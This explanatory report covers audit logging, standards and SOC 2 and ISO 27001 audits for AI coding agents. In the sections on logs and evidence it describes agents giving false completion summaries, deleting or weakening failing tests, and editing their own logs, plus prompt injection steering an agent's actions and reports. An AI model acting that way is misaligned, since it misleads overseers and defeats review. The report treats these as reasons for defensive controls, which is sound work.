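The `agent` and `responsible_person` fields identify the agent and the person separately, which a shared login would not do. The model version lets an investigator find everything that a faulty version did. `tool_call` records the specific action, including any file name or web address, because an entry that said only "used the terminal" would not help after an incident. The outcome shows whether the action succeeded, and a series of blocked attempts to read a password file may be the first sign of prompt injection.

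The approval field should distinguish a person's decision from an automatic one. Soldani notes that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, not a person, approves actions. If the log records both as "approved", an auditor may count the classifier's decisions as human oversight. AU-3 doesn't mention approvals or model versions, but the enhancement AU-3(1) lets an organisation add its own fields.

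Some tools already produce much of this. Claude Code can export permission decisions, connector connections, plugin loads and authentication events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Each event includes the ID of the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction.

### Retention and secrets in logs

Control AU-11 in SP 800-53 lets each organisation set its own retention period for audit logs. PCI DSS requires at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. One month is probably too short for coding-agent logs, because a flaw may surface long after the session that caused it.

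Keeping everything for a year would also store any passwords and customer data that appear in commands and test output. The shop could keep structured entries like the one above for a year, and full prompts and command output for 30 days in restricted storage. For incidents more than 30 days old, investigators would then know which commands ran but not what text the agent had read, and that text is the main evidence of prompt injection. A company that faces attacks from well-resourced groups may decide that keeping the full record longer is worth the extra risk.

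Software should remove recognisable secrets before it writes a log entry, since copies of the entry may reach several other systems within seconds. Short-lived tokens reduce the harm when the software misses one, because an attacker can't use a one-hour token found in last week's log.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Agents usually end a task with a summary, such as "I fixed the discount code and all tests pass". The model generates this summary the same way it generates any other text, and may leave out a failed command or describe a check it never ran. In the log entry above, two tests failed. If the agent did not run them again, the summary is false, and only the record of the tool call shows this. A manipulated agent's summary is even less reliable, because the attacker's text can also include instructions on what to report. Soldani therefore advises readers to trust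 observed evidence over an agent's summary.

The same caution applies to a log that the agent writes or can edit. Under the guidance for ISO control 8.15, users should not be able to delete or switch off logs of their own activity, but an agent running on a laptop with its developer's rights can often do both. The platform that runs the tool should therefore create each log entry and send it straight to a separate system. A company can also compare these entries with records from the repository and the network gateway, which the agent does not control.

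*ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents audit code, especially AI-generated code, for security flaws using 95 checks in 16 subject areas. The agents cannot change the audit record directly. Instead, an agent submits a structured proposal, and conventional software called the orchestrator checks it against fixed rules. If the proposal passes, the orchestrator adds it to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

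The rules cover the order of the work as well as its format. An agent must claim a task before starting it, state what stage it believes the task has reached, and include its verification checks when it finishes. It can't complete another agent's task or quietly reopen a finished one. The orchestrator rejects anything that breaks a rule.

To verify the result, the system replays the log from the beginning, rebuilds the state of the audit and compares hashes. If someone had deleted a serious finding from the saved state but not from the log, the hashes would not match. Replay cannot show that a finding was correct. Dos Santos Filho acknowledges that agents can still misunderstand the code, and that poor checks would produce a well-documented but weak audit.

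The paper proposes tests of the design but reports no results. The tests would use a small and a medium-sized repository, at least one of them largely AI-generated, and compare the system with a simple request to find vulnerabilities and with a plain checklist. There is therefore no evidence yet that the system finds more flaws or that its records are more useful to auditors.

Applying the design to ordinary coding agents would also be difficult. The log in ESAA-Security is complete because everything that enters the audit passes through the orchestrator. A coding agent that can run commands may change a file or call an outside service without creating a log entry. Its log would be complete only if the container forced every action through the software that records it. Even then, replaying the log would not restore a deleted database.

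### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, is considering a project on these problems. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users who delegate work to them, log their actions, and track the prompts and data that influence them. Tracking the data would help with prompt injection, because a system could refuse a sensitive action if the agent had just read text from an untrusted source.

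One of the three possible use cases is software development and deployment. The project would start with agents inside an organisation, where the owner has more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Maintainers of public open-source code who receive changes from strangers' agents would therefore get little help at first.

The paper mostly considers existing standards. OAuth 2.0 issues tokens that grant limited access, SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts. The paper leaves the harder questions to commenters, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to make logs of those actions tamper-proof and tie them to a person's authorisation.

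The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) covers responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents. It reports a consensus that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

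The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the federal term for AI). The centre has released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now reviews feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting deadlines. NIST staff also published a post on design principles in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The centre has not yet produced a draft project description, which would come before the practice guide with tested example configurations.

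## AI-specific additions to the general frameworks

The agent-identity project is one of several attempts to adapt general security frameworks to AI. Some are profiles, which take an existing framework and add advice for one kind of use. Others are overlays, which adjust a selection of SP 800-53 controls for one kind of system and may set some of the values those controls leave open. A few are separate standards. Most of these documents are meant for organisations that train a model or build one into a product. A company whose developers use a coding agent therefore has to check whether each document applies to it, covers code that a model writes, and is final.

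### The SSDF profile for AI models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends version 1.1 of the SSDF to the development of AI models. An executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write this profile, usually called SP 800-218A. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the profile as final in April 2026.

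The profile is for companies that develop AI models, companies that build software around a model, and organisations that acquire such products. A company that buys a coding agent is in the last group. It can use the SSDF's terms to tell the supplier what it needs, and the two can agree who carries out each task and how each will attest to its work. But deploying and operating AI systems are outside the profile's scope, so it gives little guidance on running the agent after the purchase.

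Booth and colleagues repeat the SSDF's tasks, give each one a priority, and add recommendations and milder "considerations" for AI. They also add six tasks: monitoring development environments continuously (PO.5.3), protecting training data and model weights (PS.1.2 and PS.1.3), and checking training data (PW.3.1 to PW.3.3).

Neither PW.5, on secure coding, nor PW.7, on code review, mentions code that a model writes, although advice on it would naturally belong there. Under PW.5, the profile recommends logging and validating prompts, user data and model outputs, and encoding them so that unauthorised code cannot run. This protects a product that contains a model, such as a customer-service chatbot. Under PW.7, the profile recommends including the code for AI models in review policies and scanning the models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors.

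The profile mentions AI-generated code only in its statement of scope. Its practices treat such code like human-written code, because Booth and colleagues assume that "all source code should be evaluated for vulnerabilities and other issues before use". The principle is hard to fault, but it is optimistic to assume that developers follow it, given that fewer than half of those in Sonar's survey always checked AI-generated code before committing it. PW.7.1 also still lets the organisation choose whether a person or a tool does the evaluation.

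The profile is stricter about reviewing designs than code. It changes "and/or" to "and" in the SSDF's design review task (PW.2.1), so both an independent person and an automated process must review a design, and it gives the task high priority. It makes no such change for code. An agent that goes straight from a prompt to working code may never produce a separate design, and the stricter rule would then not apply.

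On the supply chain, the profile adds SLSA alongside SBOMs in the wording of PS.3.2. It recommends tracking a model's provenance, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to train it. These records would help a customer find out where a model came from, but not which parts of a program the model wrote.

Several of the additions are still useful to a company that only uses coding agents, although Booth and colleagues wrote them for other purposes.

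| Task | Addition in the profile | Possible use with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| PO.4.1 | Consider human approval for security checks above a risk threshold | Supports review by risk tier |
| PO.5.1 | Monitor each environment continuously for plaintext secrets | Finds exposed keys, ideally before an agent reads them |
| PO.5.3 | Raise alerts when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold | Draws attention to unusual commands |
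| PW.1.1 | Consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a person | Argues against AI-only approval of sensitive changes |
| PW.4.4 | Verify an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security before use | Applies to an open model that the company runs itself |
| RV.2.2 | Set criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version | Prepares the team for a faulty model release |

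The advice under RV.2.2 includes being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means. This may be hard for a team whose agents have written most of its code for a year, because the developers may no longer know the code well enough to maintain it.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596, 2025) adds AI-specific priorities and considerations to the outcomes listed in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). These outcomes cover an organisation's cybersecurity as a whole, from governance to recovery after an attack, and software development is a small part of them. The profile does not replace any existing framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

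The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the "Secure" area deals with organisations that integrate an AI system into their environment. Examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads. A company that adopts a coding agent also fits this description, so the profile addresses users of AI more directly than SP 800-218A does.

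The CSF covers supply-chain risk and secure software development, so both subjects fit within the Cyber AI Profile. But CSF outcomes are much broader than SSDF tasks. For example, one outcome is that an organisation integrates secure development practices and monitors how well they work. The SSDF 1.2 draft notes that SSDF practices may support the CSF but do not map to it, and that different people are usually responsible for the two. A company could use the profile to decide that coding agents need attention, but would then need the SSDF or SP 800-53 to decide what a review should involve.

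NIST calls the December 2025 text of the profile an initial preliminary draft and planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST's *News & Updates* shows no new draft between 21 August and 2 December 2026. Crowell & Moring suggest that regulators and plaintiffs could use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. Its progress is therefore worth following, but there is little reason to rewrite controls around a text that may change.

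### Control overlays for SP 800-53

The overlays could eventually be the most useful of NIST's additions for companies with coding agents, because they can change a control's wording and recommend values for the parts it leaves blank. NIST started the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and it became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to change their terminology.

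The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. A company using a coding agent would need the agent overlays and perhaps the generative AI overlay. The developer overlay is for organisations that develop AI, not for programmers who use it.

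So far, only the overlay for predictive AI has gone beyond the concept stage. Predictive AI makes forecasts, such as which machine is likely to fail, and does not write code. The annotated outline for this overlay (NIST, 2026) uses two examples, equipment maintenance and job applicant screening. The outline still shows how the later overlays may work. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, matches each attack to SP 800-53 controls, and tailors those controls to the use case. Each entry gives the relevant stage of the AI life cycle, any assumptions, and the attack the control addresses.

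The sample entry for least privilege (AC-6) covers the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", whereas the ordinary control covers users and processes that act for them. Similar wording in an agent overlay would make it clearer to anyone who runs agents that a model needs its own limits.

The outline fills in few of the blanks that the controls leave to each company. Of the 11 controls in its summary table, only the one on vulnerability scanning (RA-5) has a tailored value. For the other ten, NIST plans to change only the explanation that accompanies the control. NIST describes the table as illustrative, so later overlays may go further. If they don't, a company will still have to decide for itself which changes need approval under CM-3 and which duties to separate under AC-5.

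NIST's longer list of candidate controls includes several on review and the supply chain, such as CM-3, CM-5, SR-4 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity). The outline assumes that the organisation already operates the moderate baseline, which is for systems whose failure would do serious harm. A small company that has never adopted it would have to add the baseline controls first, or work out which of them its agents need.

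NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, publish the other drafts during 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October, the project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST announced no overlay draft between then and 2 December, so the first drafts are about five months late.

The outline relies on the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy, but on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them. Comments close on 18 December. The agent overlays will probably need to take account of the new edition, which could delay them further but should make them more relevant to prompt injection.

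### The SSDF 1.2 draft

The December 2025 draft revision of the SSDF does not mention AI, and its reference list omits the SP 800-218A profile, even though four people worked on both documents. NIST prepared the draft in response to a June 2025 executive order that called for updated practices for developing and delivering software securely and reliably.

The draft adds two practices. PO.6 is about continuous improvement. Besides PO.6.1 on development environments, it has two tasks:

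- PO.6.2: find new processes, tools and techniques that prevent errors, such as programming languages that rule out whole classes of vulnerability.
- PO.6.3: improve the response to vulnerabilities and review earlier decisions, especially decisions not to issue a fix.

PO.6.2 suits AI-generated code well, although it does not make the connection itself. If a language makes a memory error impossible, neither a person nor a model can introduce it, and reviewers don't have to look for it.

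PS.4 covers reliable software updates. Its four tasks are to test releases thoroughly, deliver them in stages, provide a way to reverse them, and keep the update system dependable. Booth and colleagues would prefer customers to control when they install updates. This matters for makers of coding tools because customers able to delay updates to an editor extension could have avoided the short-lived malicious release of Nx Console.

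One of the new examples, under PW.5.1, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that code meets a specification. Such a proof is equally valid whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but it covers only what the specification contains. If the specification doesn't require a log to be private, the proof can succeed even if anyone can read the log.

The numbering differs between SP 800-218A and the SSDF draft, which may cause trouble for anyone who maintains a mapping. PW.3 covers checks on training data in SP 800-218A, but in the draft it is a retired number whose tasks have moved to PO.1.3 and PW.4.4. SP 800-218A also has a task PO.5.3 that does not exist in the draft and, because it is based on SSDF version 1.1, lacks the draft's PO.6 and PS.4. A mapping should therefore name the document and version beside each code.

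NIST aimed to publish the final text by 31 March 2026, but there is no sign that it has done so. Version 1.1 was still the final version on the project page in mid-April, and the NIST announcements from 21 August to 2 December do not include a newer version. A company that cites PO.6 or PS.4 in a contract should say that it means the draft.

### Whether to rewrite the SSDF for AI

Villa, whose employer Sonar sells code analysis, argues that the SSDF depends on three assumptions that no longer hold: tools behave the same way every time, people produce code at human speed, and the people who write code can learn secure practices. Villa adds that agents introduce new attack routes, including prompt injection and harmful instructions that persist in an agent's memory across sessions.

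Besides making code review and testing mandatory for AI-generated code, Villa wants several other changes:

- PW.5 should recognise giving an agent security rules before it writes code as a separate method from training people.
- Organisations should combine different checks, such as AI review, analysis of third-party components and automated tests during the build, because each catches problems that the others miss.
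- Supply-chain practices such as PO.3 and PS.3 should stay, but the text should make clear that they have to keep up with the faster arrival of new packages.
- NIST should align the SSDF with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, so that companies selling software in Europe do not have to do the same compliance work twice.

The point about training is the strongest, because the training required by PO.2.2 does not cover the model that writes the code. Mentioning such models explicitly in the SSDF would at least prompt organisations to decide what replaces that training.

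The argument about unpredictability is weaker. Villa argues that a model cannot certify its own output because it can produce safe code one day and unsafe code the next. Human programmers are also inconsistent, and the SSDF does not let them certify their own work either. The argument is stronger against AI reviewers, because PW.7 allows automatic analysis without requiring a tool to produce consistent results.

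Sonar's data show roughly 1,200 security issues per million lines of unverified AI-generated code, or 1.2 per 1,000 lines. That is about two and a half times the rate *SWE-chat* found for code written almost entirely by agents, but the two rates are not really comparable because different scanners count different things. Villa gives no figure for human-written code, so the Sonar figure is a reason to check AI-generated code but not to write a separate rule for it.

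NIST's technology-neutral approach has considerable advantages. No SSDF task is mandatory. If NIST made two mandatory, the SSDF would become a different kind of document, and organisations would reasonably ask why NIST chose those two. If the SSDF had referred to "AI" throughout in December 2025, its wording would already conflict with the terminology that federal agencies must now use.

A more serious problem is that a special rule for AI-generated code works only if the organisation knows which code is AI-generated, and neither labels nor detectors are reliable. A developer in a hurry could avoid the stricter rule by leaving off a label. The practical advantage of the assumption in SP 800-218A is that leaving off a label doesn't exempt code from a rule that covers all code.

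The SSDF's neutral wording does not settle who counts as the author when a developer prompts an agent, or whether a change of model requires new tests, so organisations that read it carefully can reach opposite answers. NIST could address this without changing any tasks by adding optional examples, as it did for changes in package ownership. One example might be to count the person who prompts an agent as the author of the resulting change, and another might be to manage a change of coding model like a change of compiler. In the draft, NIST invites suggestions for further examples.

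A community profile for users of AI coding tools could be more detailed than the SSDF and would be easier to revise. NIST accepts profiles from outside organisations, though it knew of none in April 2026, so an industry group could write one without waiting for the final SSDF 1.2. A profile seems better than Villa's mandatory review because it would address the questions specific to agents while keeping the same basic duties for all code.

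### Additions from outside NIST

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has more than 240 control objectives in 18 domains. It builds on the alliance's earlier matrix for cloud services and adds a domain on model security. The other domains cover familiar subjects, including change control and supply-chain management. The matrix divides responsibility among parties such as model providers and application providers, which helps a customer see what to expect from the maker of a coding agent. But it covers the security of AI systems and services, so a company still has to extend the change-control objectives to code the agent writes.

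ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 27001, but for AI. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems, so a company that uses coding agents can adopt it and seek certification. Annex A has 38 controls, on subjects such as using AI responsibly, testing AI systems and managing suppliers. None is about reviewing code written by a model. The standard is more useful for decisions made before any code exists, such as who may approve a new coding tool, what it may be used for, and who is accountable for the result.

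OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, addresses AI-assisted coding more directly. Its AI Security Verification Standard has a draft appendix for organisations that use AI coding tools. Early versions called for a documented workflow covering when and how these tools may generate, restructure or review code. A company could adopt that requirement now to settle the questions of authorship and approval that the general frameworks leave open. Because the appendix is a draft, the company should copy the wording into its own policy instead of citing a requirement number that may change.

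Canada published guidance in October 2026 on vibe coding, building software mostly by describing the desired result to an AI tool. It too is for people who use coding tools. Such guidance can reach people who have never heard of the SSDF, including staff outside the software team who build small applications for their own departments. Their applications may never pass through the company's repository, where most of its review and supply-chain controls operate.

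### The additions compared

The table covers the profiles, overlays and standards, with their status in early December 2026.

| Addition | Mainly for | Review and supply-chain checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Makers of AI models and of software that contains them; buyers of that software | Review of model code and provenance of models; treats AI-generated code like any other | Final, July 2024 |
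| Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that use AI or face attacks that use it | Follows the CSF's broad outcomes | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Users of predictive AI | Candidate controls include CM-3, CM-5, SR-4 and SR-11 | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Overlays for generative AI and agents | Users of AI assistants and agents | No draft controls yet | Proposed |
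| Overlay for AI developers | Makers of AI | No draft controls yet | Proposed |
| SSDF 1.2 | All software producers and buyers | Adds examples on package ownership and testing of dependencies; no mention of AI | Draft, December 2025; final text was due in March 2026 |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Providers and customers of AI services | General objectives on change control and suppliers | Published |
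| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Testing of AI systems and relations with suppliers; nothing specific to AI-generated code | Final, 2023 |
| OWASP appendix | Users of AI coding tools | Rules on when AI may write or review code | Draft |

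## How compliance teams adopt the controls and prove them to auditors

Most of the AI-specific additions are drafts or concern organisations that build AI systems, so for now a compliance team preparing for an audit works mainly with the general framework it already follows. The team has to decide how each control applies to coding agents, write the decision down and keep records that an outsider can check.

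### Adoption steps

The team starts by listing the AI tools in use. Purchase records and sign-in logs show what the company pays for, but they miss free extensions and personal subscriptions. Some of these appear in software inventories of developers' machines, network logs of connections to AI services, and the labels that agents leave in commits. The team should also ask developers which tools they use, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer. For each tool, the list should record an owner, the account it runs under, the data it can read and the connectors it uses.

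The team then puts each tool in a risk tier. These tiers are separate from the tiers for code changes, because a tool can leak a password while writing a harmless help page. An assistant that completes the current line and sees only the open file could go in the lowest tier. An agent that runs commands in a container and opens pull requests would go in the middle tier, and one with production credentials would go in the top tier. The tier determines who may approve the tool and how often the team reassesses it.

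EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* criticises many companies for often giving makers of software tools, including build and deployment tools, a low or medium supplier rating and few controls. EY calls this untenable because a compromise of common software can spread to everything connected to it. EY has a commercial interest in deeper audits because it sells them, but the Nx and Cursor incidents support its argument here.

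The third step is to amend existing policies. A separate AI policy is quicker to write, but it can contradict the change management policy, which is usually the one an auditor tests. For coding agents, the main decisions to add are:

- **Change management:** who counts as the author when a developer prompts an agent, and who may approve the result.
- **Secure development:** which tests the team reruns after a change of model.
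- **Access control:** whose account an agent uses, and who closes it when the project ends.
- **Supplier management:** how the company assesses the model service as well as the tool.
- **Log retention:** how long the company keeps an agent's commands, prompts and output.

Once the policies agree with one another, the team rewrites the control descriptions that auditors will test and automates evidence collection. It also needs a register of exceptions that records the reason, approver, end date and interim safeguards for each one. Exceptions without an end date tend to become the normal way of working. Counting the entries also shows when a control no longer describes how the company works, for example because one merge in five uses the emergency route.

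### A vague control rewritten

Many companies have a control that reads "changes are reviewed", without specifying which changes, who reviews them, when, or where the review is recorded. A company could satisfy it with a few approved pull requests, even if its AI agents merged hundreds of others without human review. *SOC Reports* (2026), by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, warns that controls written too broadly "may be easy to pass, but they provide little assurance". EY expects auditors to become less tolerant of such wording, and gives the example of a control that says a company fixes vulnerabilities "based on risk".

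The online shop could replace its control with this one:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of engineering owns this control and reviews all exceptions every month. |
| Trigger | The control applies to every medium- or high-tier change before it merges into the main branch, whether a person or a coding agent wrote it. |
| Author | Anyone who prompted an agent to write part of the change counts as an author. |
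| Action | A developer who is not an author reads the change and approves it. For high-tier changes, this developer has security expertise, and a release manager also approves. |
| Enforcement | The repository blocks the merge until it has recorded the required approvals. |
| Evidence | For each merge, the repository keeps the commit identifier, tier, authors, agent and model version, approvers, times and test results for 24 months. |
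| Exception | If a fault is harming customers, the on-call manager may allow a merge without review and records the reason. A developer who is not an author reviews the change within one working day. |

The trigger covers human-written code so that nobody can avoid the rule by leaving off an AI label. Low-tier changes need a separate control, especially if the organization lets an AI reviewer approve them.

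An auditor can test nearly every part of the change-approval control. They can ask a developer to try to merge an unapproved change and check that the repository blocks it. The log of branch settings shows whether an administrator turned the block off at any point in the audit period. Comparing each change's author with its approver reveals self-approval, and the register shows whether each emergency change had its later review on time.

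An approval record cannot prove that the reviewer read the code. TianPan.co, a personal blog, gives a realistic example of 300 lines of AI-written code and tests that one developer finds plausible and another approves, though neither has worked through the access rules. The blog presents a rule about approval by authorised personnel as the text of SOC 2, but the rule is typical of a company's own control, and some of the blog's statistics have no source. The blog suggests recording what reviewers checked, such as whether the change stayed within the expected components and followed the required access pattern. A reviewer can still tick those boxes carelessly, but a false specific statement is easier to challenge later than a general approval.

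The drawback of precise wording is that auditors can see when a company fails to meet it. If the shop's developers usually take two days to review an emergency change, a one-day deadline will produce a string of failures in the audit report. The shop should either speed up the reviews or set the deadline at two days.

### Collecting the evidence

For SOC 2 criterion CC8.1, which covers changes, auditors check whether the company tested security before deployment, documented the results and kept the evidence for the whole audit period, according to Accenture's *SOC 2*. The page is from the documentation for MethodAtlas, a tool that lists a project's security tests. It recommends running the tool automatically on every merge and naming each output file after the commit, so that auditors can match the evidence to the deployed code. It also recommends giving auditors a spreadsheet, because most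 SOC 2 auditors don't know the technical format that such tools use.

Accenture suggests blocking a merge if the number of security tests has fallen. This is useful with coding agents, which may delete a failing test, but it would not catch an agent that keeps the test and weakens what it checks. The tool's output only lists the tests, so the company still needs separate records of whether they passed.

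Accenture's sample settings keep evidence files for 400 days, which may be too short for an audit covering 12 months. A file from the first day would be deleted 35 days after the audit period ends, perhaps while the auditor is still working. Elsewhere, the same page recommends keeping evidence for the audit period plus 12 months, or about 730 days for the oldest file, so the shop's control specifies 24 months.

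### What surveys in 2026 found

Help Net Security's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured* reports a survey by Cycode, a security vendor, of 400 security leaders and managers in the US and UK. All of their organisations had AI-generated code, and 97% were using or piloting AI coding assistants. In the remaining 3%, about 12 organisations, the code must have come from elsewhere, such as a supplier, an open-source package or an unapproved tool. Surveys of security leaders are a poor way to count unapproved tools because respondents can report only the use they know about.

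Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026) reports a survey by the polling company Censuswide on how organisations check AI-generated code. Censuswide questioned 100 IT security leaders in the UK and US between 12 and 15 May. Of these, 67% said their developers widely used AI coding assistants. For AI-generated code, 57% used automatic enforcement, while 38% relied mainly on manual review. Ninety per cent had at least one concern, most often insecure coding patterns (29%), and 15% worried that the code did not match their internal security policies.

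With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 38% is nearly ten percentage points either way. Salt also reports that larger companies worry more about enforcing policy, but splitting such a small sample in two makes modest differences unreliable. Salt, which sells automatic enforcement, advises organisations to depend less on manual review, but its data measure how common each method is, not which one catches more flaws.

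Secure Coding Practices' *AI Code Adoption Reaches 93%, But Only 12% Meets Standard Security Practices* (2026), a press release that combines data from three companies, repeats Sonar's finding that fewer than half of developers always check AI-generated code before committing it. It also reports that 12% of organisations apply their standard security checks to AI-generated code, and that 74% could not quickly show where their code came from if a regulator asked. The release gives no sample sizes for these findings, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

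All these figures are self-reported, and a manager may believe that a policy works when developers routinely ignore it. A company can check its own compliance more reliably by comparing merges with approvals.

### What SOC 2 auditors test

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company had suitably designed controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually 6 to 12 months. Auditors interview staff, watch people carry out a control, inspect records, and sometimes repeat a check themselves. The report describes the system and lists each control with the auditor's test and its result.

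An auditor who finds one unreviewed change in a sample reports it as an exception, but may still give a favourable opinion if the problem looks minor or another control made up for it. Customers therefore need to read the list of exceptions as well as the opinion at the front of the report.

By August 2026 the AICPA, which owns the criteria, had issued none specific to AI, so auditors who want to know about coding agents devise their own evidence requests. According to TianPan.co, they have started asking who or what initiated a change, whether a person checked what the tests were designed to cover, and whether the company can reconstruct the change months later. The second question is the most valuable when an agent writes both the code and its tests. The third is reasonable if it means keeping the commit and session records, but not if it means getting a model to produce the same code again.

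So two companies with the same kind of agent may face different audits. A team can reduce the uncertainty by showing its rewritten controls to the auditor before the audit period starts. If the auditor objects in month 11 to how the controls define an author, the company will have collected most of a year's evidence under a definition the auditor rejects.

A coding tool's SOC 2 report covers the vendor's controls, so it does not replace the compliance team's own work. The report usually lists things the vendor expects customers to do, such as removing former employees' accounts. The vendor may also leave out a supplier's controls, such as those of the company that runs the model, if the report identifies the exclusion.

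A company can ask its auditor to add criteria to a SOC 2 report, for example from the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, as long as the auditor can test them objectively. This option is most useful to companies that sell an AI service, since most of the matrix concerns such services. A company that only uses coding agents would probably gain more from a precise control under CC8.1.

### Templated reports

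The AICPA has been warning about the quality of SOC 2 audits in 2026. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the institute's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for an audit. Some promise a result within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot give an audit opinion themselves, so some refer clients to a network of small firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such firms can be identical except for the client's logo.

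In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, how to address risks in SOC 2 audits. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may compare several audits, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm ignored the differences between its clients. The reviewer can then classify the audits as "nonconforming", or below professional standards, and the firm may have to accept outside checks. The AICPA planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting on 1 June.

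Templated audits work especially poorly for coding agents. A standard test that changes are reviewed might check only that different accounts submitted and approved each change. It would then accept a change that a developer's agent submitted from its own account and the same developer approved. An auditor who had asked how the company writes code would know to check whether the approver was also the person who prompted the agent.

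The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and the accountants in the article partly agree. Software that pulls records directly from a repository saves clients from submitting dozens of screenshots and makes it practical to check every change. The accountants have an interest in the dispute too, because the low-cost firms are taking their business.

The stronger objection is that the tool provider may control the audit. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about contracts that shift professional judgement or access to evidence to the provider. An auditor who sees only the records selected by a vendor's dashboard can't tell whether others are missing. Before hiring an audit firm, a company should ask about its sampling, independence and latest peer review results, as the magazine recommends. The company should also ask how the firm will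 test changes written by agents, because a firm that gives every client the same answer probably hasn't thought about it.

### How ISO 27001 certification differs

A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains, although companies often call it one. ISO/IEC 27001 does lead to a certificate, which normally lasts three years with smaller surveillance audits each year.

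| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | An independent accounting firm | A certification body |
| Main question | Did the company's listed controls meet the criteria during the period? | Does the company's management system meet the standard? |
| What customers see | Each control, the test and the result | The scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability |
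| Typical sign of a problem with agents | An exception in a test of changes | A risk assessment that omits them |

The ISO auditor also samples records, but pays more attention to how the company finds and treats its risks. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when the company proposes or makes a significant change. Giving agents write access to the code is surely a significant change for a software company. If the latest assessment doesn't mention agents, an auditor could reasonably report a nonconformity, even if every sampled change had an approval.

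Customers learn less from the certificate itself because it does not list test results. For example, SolarWinds, which sells network management software, publishes the scope of its current certificate. The scope covers the management system that supports the development, maintenance, operation and support of its products, under version 4.0 of its statement of applicability. A customer would have to ask for that statement to learn whether the company includes the controls on secure coding, separation of duties and change management. A narrower scope, such as "hosting of customer data", could leave out the developers and their agents.

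### What a sample can miss

Auditors commonly test a control on a sample of 25 or so items. If a share *p* of all changes skipped review and the auditor picks *n* changes at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the unreviewed ones is about:

(1 − p)^n

For *p* = 5% and *n* = 25, the chance of missing the problem entirely is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The table gives this chance for other values of *p* and *n*.

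| Share of changes that skipped review | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

A clean sample of 25 is therefore consistent with a fairly high failure rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only rates above about 11%. A clean sample of 60 rules out rates above about 5%.

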